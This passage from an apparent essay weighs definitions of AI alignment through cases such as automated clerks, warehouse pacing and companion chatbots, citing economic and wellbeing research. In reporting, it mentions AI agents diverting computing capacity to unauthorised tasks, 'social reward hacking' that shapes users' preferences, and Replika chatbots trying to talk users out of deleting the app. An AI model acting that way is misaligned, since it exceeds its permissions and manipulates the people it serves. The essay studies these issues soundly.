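Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that the reassuring result fails when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, which they say is true, "for practical purposes", of all economies. Price changes then have real effects on welfare, and taxes or subsidies could almost always make everybody better off. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had made much the same point in the title of *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a certain event happens. Nobody sells the one a young clerk would need, which would pay out if software took over clerical work before she retired.

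Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, apply this to workers displaced by machines. In their model, these workers take time to move into new occupations and can borrow only a limited amount while they do. Their earnings drop at once and partly recover later, so they need money most in the early years. Firms value future profits as their shareholders do, and the shareholders are under no such pressure. Firms therefore automate too fast, since slower automation would leave workers more income in those early years. The outcome would be efficient if workers could insure themselves before firms automated their occupations.

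Beraja and Zorzi assume a government with no preference for equality and find that it would still benefit from taxing automation. When they fit the model to the American economy, the best tax starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and has almost disappeared by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of the transition from 15 years to 22. The welfare of workers in automated occupations rises by the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The theory allows for a policy under which nobody loses, but that policy combines the tax with measures to steer workers between occupations.

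Insurance would not solve a different problem, which is that workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a model in which each firm that automates keeps the whole saving on wages but loses only a fraction of the sales that disappear when its former employees spend less. To apply this model to the clerks, suppose they work for ten identical firms and spend half their income on what those firms sell. Replacing a clerk saves her firm $30,000 and lowers her income by $15,000. She then spends $7,500 less in the sector, and her former firm loses a tenth of that, or $750. Suppose too that the cost of fitting the agent into a post rises steadily from nothing for the easiest post to $60,000 for the hardest. Each firm will then replace about 49% of its clerks. If the ten firms could decide together, still caring only about profit, they would replace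 37.5%.

Even a far-sighted firm would automate up to the 49%, because doing so is profitable whatever the other nine firms do. A voluntary agreement would collapse for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income raises living standards without changing the incentive to automate, and that retraining narrows the gap without closing it. Only a tax on each automated task closes it, and in this example the tax would be $6,750. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector and that wages stay fixed. They report that relaxing these assumptions does not remove the effect once it has set in. Relaxing them does matter a good deal to the clerks' case, where the owner gains twice what the clerks lose and might spend some of that gain.

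These models show that a pecuniary externality can be a real inefficiency, so the textbook objection does not settle the clerks' case. But the models support only slower automation, and in both of them the ideal government would still let many firms replace many clerks. Neither model shows that any particular agent should not have the job. How much income displaced workers lose, and for how long, is an empirical question.

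### Efficiency without compensation

The reply from distribution would hold even if every market were complete. When gains and losses cancel, they cancel in dollars, and the logarithmic calculation shows how much the value of a dollar can depend on who has it. A defender of markets can accept this and still say that firms should automate wherever doing so raises total income, and that the government should redistribute afterwards. The clerks' case seems to fit that answer well, because the owner is better off in the third column of the table than in the first, and no one else is worse off.

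But an outcome counts as efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if the owner never pays the clerks. Governments may also struggle to compensate them well. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, argues that limits on what governments know prevent them from neatly separating questions of fairness from questions of efficiency. A government that does not know who lost what because of AI has to base taxes and compensation on rough proxies.

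Recent American proposals show how rough these remedies can be. In August 2026 three House Democrats introduced a bill to counter mass unemployment caused by AI (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A Senate bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). The 40 clerks have found other work, so longer benefits would not make up their lost pay, and the token tax would help them only if they wanted one of the new jobs or used the new services. The transition insurance Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable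 plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) is closer to what they lack, since it would supply the missing market.

### What a divided society wants

This view assumes that society has a ranking for an AI system to follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common version of this idea, that a system serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is no fully satisfactory way to build such an aggregate from people's rankings alone.

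Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking of policies. Three voters must choose between banning the replacement of clerks, taxing it and taking no action. Anna prefers a ban to a tax and a tax to no action. Ben prefers a tax to no action and no action to a ban. Carla would rather leave firms alone, but she dislikes taxes so much that a ban is her second choice. Majorities then prefer a ban to a tax, a tax to no action, and no action to a ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that other voting methods also face this kind of difficulty. With more than two options, no method can do all of the following: handle any combination of individual rankings, always produce a consistent social ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

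Arrow's theorem does not refute the calculation for the clerks, because the calculation compares how much a clerk loses with how much the owner gains. Arrow excluded such comparisons because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists have moved beyond purely negative readings of the theorem and study what relaxing his assumptions makes possible. But anyone who uses logarithms to avoid Arrow's result has to defend them to an owner who rejects them.

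Korinek and Balwit instead drop the demand for a complete ranking and define a socially aligned system as one that respects the *partial ordering* on which people generally agree. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on which of B and C is better. A system violates social alignment only if it chooses something that society generally agrees is worse. Rights often work like this, since they settle a few important questions and leave the rest open.

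If the partial ordering required the owner and the 40 clerks to be unanimous, an agent could replace the clerks and pay them nothing without violating it. The options are to keep the clerks, to replace them and pay each $16,000 a year, and to replace them and pay nothing. All 41 people prefer replacement with payment to no replacement, so keeping the clerks when paid replacement is available would violate the ordering. But the ordering does not rank unpaid replacement against either alternative, because the owner likes it best and the clerks like it least. In effect each person has a veto, which the owner can use to keep the ordering from condemning his own conduct.

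Korinek and Balwit allow for this by accepting near-universal agreement. The higher threshold also prevents cycles like the one above. A voter with a consistent ranking of three options can support at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the steps cannot all have more than two-thirds support. Unpaid replacement would now count as misaligned, because 40 people out of 41 object to it. But 40 out of 41 might also vote to share out the owner's $2 million. A larger electorate that wanted cheaper services would outvote the clerks just as easily, so the result depends heavily on who votes.

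People within the same country disagree about automation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Of those who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading a short pessimistic statement by a fictitious politician raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, so some of these preferences are not firmly held.

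People agree less about what the intervention should be. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in June and let them choose any number of measures. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. A ban on AI attracted 17.7%, and only 8.7% chose to do nothing. Support for banning the replacement of workers with AI also depends on which occupation the ban would protect. The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code* found 44% in favour of a ban for software engineers and 41% against, and an even split for manufacturing. For many other professions, opposition exceeded support by more than ten points. People may come closest to agreeing on compensation. In a poll that Gizmodo reported, nearly 60% of Americans, including half of Donald Trump's voters, thought helping workers who lose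 their jobs to AI was more important than incentives for technology companies.

Sixty per cent is enough to pass a law, but it falls short of the general agreement that the definition requires. Under the current partial ordering, the clerks' agent is therefore probably not socially misaligned, which is surprising because the definition was designed to take account of people like the clerks. Korinek and Balwit would answer that governance exists to settle such disagreements, and that the ordering will grow as people settle them. Until then, anyone who calls the agent misaligned should acknowledge that they are taking a side in a political argument.

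### When only a tax would help

Suppose people settle the matter with a law that makes the firm pay each clerk $15,000 a year. Summed utility goes from 13.8 below its starting point to 0.26 above it, though the agent is unchanged. If social alignment were a property of the agent alone, the law could not have changed it. One could reply that social alignment is a relation between the agent and its surroundings, just as a car can become illegally parked overnight because the council has put up a sign. But the car's owner can move it, whereas the agent has no better option. If it refuses the work, society loses $600,000 a year, and if it does the work badly, the firm will buy another agent.

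Korinek and Balwit propose that society should impose some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who operate them. This makes good sense for lending, since it is easier to tell whether an algorithm is biased than whether a loan officer is. It would help the clerks less. Few firms would choose an agent that insisted on compensation for their staff when they could buy one that did not. If the law required every agent to insist on it, the agents would be enforcing a compensation scheme that the state could have run itself.

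The word "misaligned" is more useful where changing the system would help. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert part of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. Labour and AI services complement each other in the model, so a firm with fewer useful AI services wants to hire fewer people, and workers would be better off if the agents followed instructions. The clerks' agent, by contrast, replaces the clerks by following instructions. The warehouse system also harms people while following instructions, but an engineer can help by capping the pace.

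*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) responds to cases like the clerks' by extending the word "alignment" to the economy, and argues that people must align the economic system with human values before they can align AI with them. Blaming the economic system is more plausible than blaming the agent, but this view also implies that a developer could do everything right and still have built a misaligned agent that no design change would fix. It seems better to call the firm's *use* of the agent socially misaligned if society generally agrees that the firm should have compensated the clerks, and to call the agent itself misaligned only for harms that a different design would reduce.

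This distinction is harder to maintain for a system that could do everybody's job. Korinek and Balwit suggest that nearly everyone would agree that it is undesirable to develop such a system without first ensuring that people have the means to live. Public provision would still be the remedy, and the system might still have no design flaw. But without that provision, the partial ordering would count against building the system at all, and its developers decide whether to build it.

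## The view that AI should preserve cooperation and good work

A payment of $15,000 a year would replace the clerks' lost wages, but not their working life together. They used to cover for one another, argue about the holiday rota and train new colleagues, none of which the agent has to do. Jonker, a philosopher writing in 2023, thinks that AI safety researchers should study such losses. He is concerned with what people learn by working together, so he would have reason to worry about the clerks even if their new jobs paid better.

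### What work teaches

Jonker assumes that a fair and stable society depends on people's general readiness to cooperate. He defends this only briefly, but many political philosophers share the assumption. Hobbes's successors justify the state by the benefits of cooperation, and Rawls thought of a just society as a fair system of cooperation. Jonker concludes only that people should be wary of threats to the cooperation that already exists, not that they should maximise it.

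His next premise is that work teaches people to cooperate as citizens. Most adults have to work, and most workers have to get along with strangers who have different backgrounds and opinions. Jonker thinks this is why it was wise for American civil rights law to concentrate on the workplace. Work also gives people loose acquaintances, who tell them about ideas and job openings. Complex work exercises abilities that voters need, such as taking in information and reasoning with people who disagree. He cites the political scientists Almond and Verba, who argued in 1963 that people's experience of authority and autonomy at work affects how willing they are to appeal to officials or form lobbying groups.

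This is plausible but hard to prove, because people who speak up at work may already be inclined to speak up elsewhere. It is also truer of working on a hospital ward than of working as a night watchman. Jonker concedes that in a society without work, other institutions might teach the same lessons, but he worries that losing the old institutions won't be enough to make new ones appear.

### The cooperative interface

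How well people cooperate depends on their surroundings as well as their characters. Jonker uses the term *cooperative interface* for the tools, buildings, rules and habits that together determine how people can cooperate and which ways are easy. For example, a colleague who could shut their office door but leaves it open is telling others that they may come in. Open-plan offices removed this signal by removing the door, and Jonker cites research suggesting that people in them talk face to face less and send more electronic messages.

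The assembly line changed factories in a similar way. It greatly increased cooperation in the sense that a manufacturer could coordinate many more workers than before. But it also fixed each worker to one spot, made conversation harder and made work feel less meaningful. Jonker denies that anyone can simply say whether the line produced more cooperation or less. It changed the kind of cooperation, and people have to decide which kind they value because that can't be settled by measurement.

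His most detailed example is the trading floor. Before electronic trading arrived in the 1980s, traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stood in a pit and shouted. Tall men with loud voices did well, because brokers could see and hear them. Traders also dealt with the same people repeatedly, so returning favours and having a good reputation mattered. People took all this so much for granted that the first proposal for an electronic exchange gave each trader a named figure on the screen, which could stand in only one pit at a time. Modern exchanges instead use an anonymous list of orders, open to anyone with a connection. By the time Jonker wrote, high-frequency trading algorithms accounted for about half the volume on American exchanges. The firms that run them keep secrets even from their own staff, and their race for speed imposes costs on ordinary investors.

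The electronic exchange gave traders the quick way to buy and sell that they wanted. The old relationships could disappear without any trader wanting them to. The example supports Jonker's main claim, that a system can match its users' goals and still change how people cooperate. It is less clear that the change was for the worse. A short man with a quiet voice might well prefer the new market, and Jonker acknowledges that it opened trading to people the pit had kept out.

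From cases like this, Jonker conjectures that AI will reduce the need for close relationships within an industry, and with it the influence of the people who used to broker them. Advertising seems to have changed as finance did, with automated auctions replacing long acquaintance between agencies and clients. He also conjectures that people will come to treat one another more as they treat AI agents. If millions of people give orders all day to an assistant with a woman's name and voice, they may come to expect more service from women. Jonker does not claim to have confirmed either conjecture, but offers both as examples of what researchers should investigate.

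### Whether this is ordinary value alignment

One objection is that if people value cooperation, a system aligned with their values will protect it. Jonker's "social alignment" would then be value alignment with cooperation as an added goal.

His practical answer is that what we call the subject matters less than the fact that it has been neglected. People who work on value alignment study questions such as whether a system will let its operators shut it down, or will find ways to score well without doing its task. They have mostly ignored how AI affects the way people deal with one another, and a separate name might attract researchers to the subject. This argument justifies doing the research, but someone could accept it and still conclude that the subject belongs to the sociology of work rather than to alignment.

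Jonker also argues that the two ideas differ in principle. Value alignment, as he understands it, is the problem of engineering a system so that its consequences fit people's goals. Those consequences depend on how people and institutions respond to the system, and on what many systems do together, and neither is a feature of the system's design. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. When the Dutch police introduced an algorithm for predicting crimes, its output was so opaque that they created a new job for people who could interpret it. These interpreters gained power because they were soon guiding what officers did in the field. An engineer could not have foreseen this by examining only the algorithm.

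The argument works against Christiano's definition but not against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's covers the outcomes of running a system, which include whatever people do in response. Engineers in other fields routinely allow for such responses; footbridge designers, for example, have to consider what happens when a crowd falls into step.

Jonker's better argument is that people partly form their goals by cooperating, as they learn what others need and change their minds. Value alignment assumes that people have goals for a system to respect. Suppose the warehouse system sets a pace that leaves no time to talk. After five years, the workers who minded the silence have left and the others have got used to it. A machine of the kind Russell proposed, which learns what people value by watching them, would infer that the workers are content to say nothing all day. It could satisfy their preferences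 perfectly, but only because the warehouse system had shaped them.

This is a gap in any definition of alignment that takes people's present wants as the standard, but not in every definition. Gabriel's list of things a system might align with includes a person's interests. If companionship is good for people whether or not they miss it, a system that removes it is misaligned with their interests. Jonker has therefore identified a neglected subject and a good reason to distrust preferences, but he has not shown that the concept of value alignment is too narrow to include cooperation.

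How Jonker's view applies to the clerks depends on the other work they found. They can go on learning what work teaches them if their new jobs bring them into contact with other people. A clerk who moves to a busy reception desk may lose nothing, while one who spends the day alone in a van, taking instructions from an app, loses a good deal. The companion case falls within Jonker's agenda if the user sees less of other people, since he wants researchers to ask how AI affects how often people have contact with each other.

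### Algorithmic management and satisfaction at work

This view depends largely on what AI is doing to jobs. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes any firm that draws up its rota with software, even if the software doesn't use AI. But more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, which rota software alone is unlikely to explain.

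The managers mostly liked the tools, and 60% said their own decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. According to the OECD, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The last figure is striking because these managers use the tools to manage others and have some reason to think well of them.

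Surveys of workers give a more negative picture. The think tank FEPS summarises a Norwegian survey that associates algorithmic management with less autonomy, more work, more stress and lower job satisfaction, though its author thinks workplace conditions can prevent this. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* uses data from more than 8,000 employees in 27 EU countries. Those more exposed to AI systems, automated tracking and algorithms that allocate work had slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The association was weak, and neither survey can establish that the software caused these outcomes.

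Studies of AI at work in general have found little harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* (2025), by Giuntella, Stella and colleagues, used two decades of data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. According to Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*, the study found no clear evidence that exposure to AI damaged mental health or job satisfaction. Physical health may have improved slightly, especially among workers without a degree. Following people over time is better than surveying them once, but nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT.

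More recent evidence comes from a nationally representative 2023 survey of 5,742 employees in Finland, which asked them directly whether they used AI in their own work. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analysed the survey and found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. AI users were more engaged, meaning that they were more likely to describe themselves as enthusiastic, vigorous and happy when deep in their work. Perhaps AI made their work more interesting, or perhaps enthusiastic people were quicker to take it up. Only about 9% of employees used AI, and fewer than 2% said without reservation that it was essential to their work. An effect on satisfaction would have had to be quite large to show up in so small a group, and AI has become far more capable since 2023.

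The German and Finnish results are compatible with the Norwegian ones, because using an AI tool is a different experience from being directed by one. A translator can decide when to use an AI system, but a warehouse worker directed by one has to follow the system's instructions. Averages for "AI at work" combine the two experiences, so a small average effect may hide a benefit to translators and harm to warehouse workers.

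How a firm uses such control also matters. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers, found that treating workers well was associated with better wellbeing to much the same extent at every level of algorithmic control. Good treatment helped performance least in what the study calls the "murky middle", where software controlled the work in ways workers could not make sense of. It helped more where there was little control, or where control was strict but the rules were clear and workers could get mistakes corrected. So a firm that wants strict control has an interest in explaining it to workers.

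### Learning a job with AI

Job quality includes skill, and AI may affect skill without anyone noticing. An employer can soon see whether a new programmer finishes her tasks, but may not find out for years whether she understood them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could consult a chat assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

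The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI made more errors while they worked and learned from having to fix them. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

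How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as much as the people without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. The comparison between the two randomly assigned halves is much more reliable, though it measures only what people remembered a few minutes later.

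Other research supports this but doesn't settle how lasting the damage is. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them entered contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to help them practise and excluding those who have it do the work for them. Programmers who submit identical work could still differ widely in skill.

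*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody has yet established whether AI is eroding skill across the economy. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people, but they show what people produced, not what they could have done alone.

Some workers also say that AI has extended what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that 45% described doing familiar work faster, while 37% described work that had previously been beyond them. These are self-reports, and people who can do something with AI may still be unable to do it without. That may not matter for many skills, such as long division. It matters where someone must catch the AI's mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin found that the gap in their experiment was largest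 for that skill.

The assistant in the experiment did as its users asked. It was misaligned with them only if they also wanted to learn and it ignored that. Their employer might want both the code and programmers who can check it. The employer would then have to say so, because judging the system by completed tasks will not show whether the programmers can check the code. Telling people to practise unaided may not be enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

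Jonker's concern applies here too, because a novice who asks a chatbot does not have to ask a colleague at the next desk, and so may never get to know them. Anthropic's list of questions for future research includes whether learning from AI differs from learning from a colleague.

### Three ways to hurt a warehouse worker

In the warehouse case, the same back injuries can arise in different ways. The managers may have given the system a bad target, they may know about the injuries and accept them, or several systems may cause the injuries together.

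A target can be bad even if it mentions safety. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, which keep people off work, but 77% more lesser injuries, such as sprains and strains. The researchers attribute the increase at least partly to a faster pace. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), workers in the robotic warehouses found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items an hour.

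Suppose the invented warehouse has 50 severe and 100 lesser injuries a year, and a new system changes them by the same percentages. Severe injuries fall to 30 and lesser ones rise to 177, so the total rises from 150 to 207. Firms often measure safety by lost workdays, and by that measure the warehouse has become much safer. If the managers wanted to keep their workers from getting hurt, they gave the system the wrong measure. Once somebody tells them about the strains, they can correct this by counting those too.

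Other managers already know about the harm. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, then under Senator Bernie Sanders, accuses Amazon of accepting injuries as a cost of doing business. In 2020 an internal Amazon team called Project Soteria studied two temporary pandemic policies, more time off and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed requirements. The team found that both lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders refused because they worried about lower productivity and late deliveries. A year later another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a worker in one role could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon tested a way to enforce that limit but did not adopt it.

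Amazon disputes this account. In a blog post quoted in Carrier Management (2024), the company said the Elderwand pilot had shown the proposed measure to be "ineffective". In its own statement, Amazon argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its warehouses became faster. This argument is weak, because better equipment could have reduced injuries even if a slower pace would have reduced them further. The committee's evidence is also limited. Amazon gave it only 285 documents, so its staff relied heavily on workers who came forward with complaints. An earlier survey of Amazon workers, reported in Fortune (2023), gives these complaints some support. Workers who had trouble keeping up were more likely to be hurt, although 63% of workers agreed that Amazon made safety a high priority.

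It is also unclear what Amazon's leaders believed. They had a second team check Soteria's findings, and that team suggested that the injured workers were frail. An employer who receives evidence of a harm and finds a reason to doubt it is neither ignorant of the harm nor openly willing to cause it. This matters less for the definition than it may seem, because the system does what the managers want in either case.

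The remaining possibility is that no single system is at fault. Suppose one program assigns shifts, another sets the pace and a third starts disciplinary proceedings against anyone who falls behind. The first gives a man a late shift followed by an early one, which is within the rules. The second sets a pace that a rested worker could manage. The third correctly records that he was slow. He hurts his back hurrying to avoid a warning, even though each program has met its specification. Most of the American firms that the OECD surveyed used ten or more kinds of tool, so such combinations are probably common, and they may explain why so many managers could not say who was accountable. The same thing can happen between firms. If every warehouse in town adopts a similar system, a worker who leaves one because of the pace will face a similar pace at the next.

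The definitions treat these harms differently.

| Definition | The target omits something the managers want | The managers know of the harm and accept it | Several systems cause the harm together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Counts only if the system would ignore a correction | Does not count | Does not count if each system is trying to do what its operator wants |
| Direct alignment | Counts | Does not count | Counts only if it defeats the operators' goals |
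| Social alignment | Counts if people generally agree that a better option was available | Counts on the same condition | Counts on the same condition, but is hard to pin on one system |
| Outcome alignment | Counts if the results are bad overall | Counts on the same condition | Counts if one judges the systems together |
| Jonker's social alignment | Counts if it damages cooperation | Counts on the same condition | Counts on the same condition |

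The harm that managers knowingly accept is morally the worst of these, yet intent alignment and direct alignment both exclude it. Defenders of those definitions can reply that the managers are to blame, and that calling the system misaligned would give them an excuse. Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit define it, does cover this harm. People may well agree on a better option in this case, since hardly anyone thinks that delivering a parcel slightly earlier justifies damaging a worker's spine.

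Jonker's test has the odd result that a system could injure people and escape his criticism if they stayed on good terms with one another, because an injury is not in itself a failure of cooperation. Others would still criticize such a system. In practice, the two kinds of damage may occur together. Workers told the committee's staff that to keep up with the required rate they regularly skipped safety measures, such as asking a teammate to help them lift something heavy.

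## The view that alignment includes the wellbeing of users

People who think that alignment includes users' wellbeing argue that a user's high ratings do not settle whether an assistant is good for him. The user in the companion case chose his assistant, can delete it at any time, and rates it highly. Unlike a warehouse worker with a sore back, who knows that something is wrong, he has no complaint. They also worry that developers who train on such ratings will widen the gap between what he likes and what benefits him.

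### How training on ratings can go wrong

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. People compare answers, and developers train a preference model to predict which answers people will like. They then train the assistant using those predictions as the reward. Developers now also use other methods, such as training on examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central, and most of it records what people wanted in the moment.

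Suppose the companion's developer trains it on its own users' ratings. One evening a user tells it that his sister hasn't phoned for a month. The companion could sympathise and then either ask him to say more or suggest that he ring her. Users in his position prefer the first reply 60% of the time, perhaps because it doesn't require them to act. In the standard mathematical model of such choices, this preference corresponds to a difference in reward of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

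Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model gave the two replies equally often. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained companion gives the first reply 60% of the time, which matches what users prefer. If the weight is 0.1, the odds of the first reply rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the companion gives it 98% of the time, even though 40% of users would rather hear the suggestion.

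The reward does not depend on whether he rings his sister. Six months later he has lost the habit of phoning anybody, and he prefers the first reply 80% of the time. His higher ratings look like progress to the developer. Rewarding long conversations instead of high ratings would probably make things worse, since people can keep talking without thinking the conversation is good.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to alignment researchers' usual assumption that a person's goals are fixed in advance and unaffected by the system. But a long relationship with an assistant can change both what people want and how they judge what they get. The paper uses the term *socioaffective alignment* for aligning AI with human goals while taking account of this mutual influence.

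They call the corresponding failure *social reward hacking*. Ordinary reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, a system gets its score by using social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that harm their long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone planning it, but some cases are fairly blatant. Chatbots from the companion company Replika, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

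Even when an AI companion avoids social reward hacking, it can be hard to decide what it should do. Kirk and colleagues describe conflicts within a single person, for example between a user's immediate comfort and his long-term wellbeing. He may also need help making decisions but want them to be his own. The companion may relieve his loneliness while making it easier to avoid other people, whose company takes more effort. Kirk and colleagues relate these conflicts to needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, but do not offer a formula for resolving them.

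### Avoiding harm and doing good

In *Positive Alignment*, researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere argue that the field has neglected half of its task. The familiar half, which they call *negative alignment*, consists of preventing AI systems from causing harm, keeping them under control and making them difficult to misuse. *Positive alignment* would add active support for human and ecological flourishing. They compare the field to psychology, which concentrated on mental illness for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists learned a great deal from this, but studying disorders could not show them what a good life was.

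Their main complaint about negative alignment is that it sets a minimum standard but gives developers nothing higher to aim for. The companion could refuse to help with weapons, never insult anyone and respond properly to a suicidal user, and still be a poor influence on an ordinary lonely man. A developer who only removes faults is also likely to discover many of them after they have hurt somebody. The paper suggests that a model trained to support flourishing might avoid faults such as flattery without a separate fix for each. The idea is attractive, but the support for it is mostly another analogy, to findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms.

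The line between preventing harm and doing good is less clear than the terms suggest. Most people would say that the companion harmed its user if he had three close friends before he downloaded it and has none now, but if he had none before, it may only have failed to help. The companion might behave the same way in both cases. Negative alignment could therefore cover many of people's worries about companions, provided that developers count the slow loss of friendships as a harm.

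Whether he is worse off depends on what wellbeing is, and *Positive Alignment* groups theories of wellbeing into four families. On *hedonic* theories, the companion is good for him if it makes him happier over his life as a whole. On *conative* theories, wellbeing depends on fulfilling informed desires and the desires a person wishes he had, so he may be doing badly if he wishes he wanted to see his sister. On *objective list* theories, friendship is good for him whether or not he misses it. On *perfectionist* theories, wellbeing depends on using human capacities excellently, including courage and practical wisdom, and a companion that agrees with everything gives him little practice at either.

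The paper does not choose among these theories because it treats all four as contributing to flourishing. For example, virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, and achieving them brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but it gives little guidance when the theories conflict. If the user is happy and does not want friends, a developer who wants to help him has to decide which theory to act on, or let him decide.

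### What companions do to loneliness

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested some of these worries in a four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

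Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. ChatGPT may not have caused either change, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and the holidays or the season could have caused them instead. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after accounting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

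According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the preregistered research questions concerned voice and topic, and the random assignment supports firmer conclusions about these. The differences were tiny. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned to personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.06 points *less* dependent (on a scale from 1 to 5) than those with a free choice. Neither result is much of a guide to the effects of companion chatbots, because the average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and more than 70% had never used one.

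*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several other experiments that included better comparisons. In one set, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, college students with a companion designed for wellness fared better than those without it.

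Evidence about longer use is less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research suggesting that heavy, dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly for users who already lack support from other people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes more mixed results. Users described feeling understood and rehearsing social situations, while an analysis of social media posts found more signs of distress among companion users.

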